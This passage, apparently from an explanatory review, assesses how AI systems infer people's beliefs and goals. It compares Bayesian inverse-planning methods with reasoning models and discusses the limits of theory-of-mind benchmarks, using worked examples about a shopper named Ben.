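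A Bayesian procedure may not always be the better choice. In the table, o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, beat thought-tracing without using such a procedure. But thought-tracing did better than o1 on the three other benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that reasoning models beat similar models without such training on one benchmark and lost every comparison on another. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), accuracy on theory-of-mind questions tended to fall as reasoning grew longer, which suggests that the structure of the reasoning matters more than its length. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) found that reasoning did make answers more reliable, but could not measure by how much.

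A planner still seems to help when the details of the action matter. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (Shah, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) models people who stack blocks or cross obstacle courses, including the effects of gravity. For instance, someone may pick up one block so that the blocks resting on it fall into place. The model's inferences were consistently closer to human judgements than ChatGPT 5's direct answers were.

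*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a test that needs no answer key. It asks GPT-4o what people with various beliefs and desires would do, applies Bayes' rule to those predictions, and checks whether the result matches the beliefs and desires GPT-4o infers from the action. A more lenient version only requires that the inferred beliefs and desires would lead GPT-4o to predict the same action. The paper concludes that GPT-4o did not have a consistent theory of how minds produce behaviour. A model could fail this test and still score well on a benchmark by using a different rule of thumb for each type of question.

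### Questions with one right answer

A score of 95.5 per cent shows that a system can track what a simulated person has seen and wants while searching for household objects, but it is weaker evidence that the system can infer what people value. The software that made the videos gave each person a goal to pursue, and the answer key assumes that she pursues it sensibly. If she walks past a wine glass, the correct answer is that she doesn't want one, whereas a real person might have left the glass because it was dirty. Jin and colleagues also tested BIP-ALM on videos in which three people controlled the figure. It handled their less regular behaviour, but the researchers had still told these people what to look for.

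Benchmark designers also tend to avoid ambiguity. Each question in MMToM-QA has one answer that is clearly more likely. When Kim and colleagues found errors in another benchmark, BigToM, they had people answer 600 of its questions again and kept the 249 on which more than 90 per cent agreed. This is a sensible way to remove bad questions, but it also removes good ones on which reasonable people differ. If a question asked whether Ben buys anchovies for himself or for a friend, and gave only his receipts, the right answer would be that nobody can tell. A system that gave "himself" a probability of 0.51 would get the same mark as one that gave it 0.99, though only the lower probability would give an assistant a reason to ask Ben.

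AutoToM's utility adds to this problem because it rewards certainty whether or not the evidence justifies it. That helps with questions that have a clear answer. But if one set of assumptions gives a confident answer about what Ben values and another leaves the matter open, the utility scores the first set higher.

Multiple-choice questions also include the right hypothesis among the options. The survey *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers had tested BIP-ALM and its extension to several people only with such questions. Outside a test, the system has to come up with the right hypothesis itself. Generating more proposals helps only if the language model has some chance of producing the right one. If that chance is one in ten for each independent proposal, four proposals will all miss it 66 per cent of the time, and twenty will all miss it 12 per cent of the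 time.

When a person kept coming across an object and leaving it, the language models used in thought-tracing tended to generate the hypothesis that she was looking for that object. If all four hypotheses contain this mistake, reweighting them can't correct it. GPT-4o with thought-tracing and step-by-step reasoning answered 93.1 per cent of the questions about beliefs correctly, but only 42.9 per cent of those about goals.

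The probabilities calculated with Bayes' rule don't show whether an explanation is missing. Suppose an observer of Ben considers only that he likes anchovies, with a probability of 0.71, or that he mistook the can, with a probability of 0.29. Ben then gives the can to a friend, which had only a 0.05 chance under either explanation, so the probabilities don't change. If the observer had also considered that Ben was buying for a friend, with a starting probability of 0.3 and a 0.9 chance that he would then hand over the can, that explanation would now have a probability of 0.89.

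An observer can guard against this by reserving some probability for "something else". If that probability starts at 0.1, and the observer assumes that an unknown explanation would give the gift a probability of 0.5, it rises to 0.53 when Ben gives the can away. The observer then knows to look for new explanations. But this works only if the observer sees Ben do something the listed explanations didn't predict, and Ben may always give the anchovies away out of sight.
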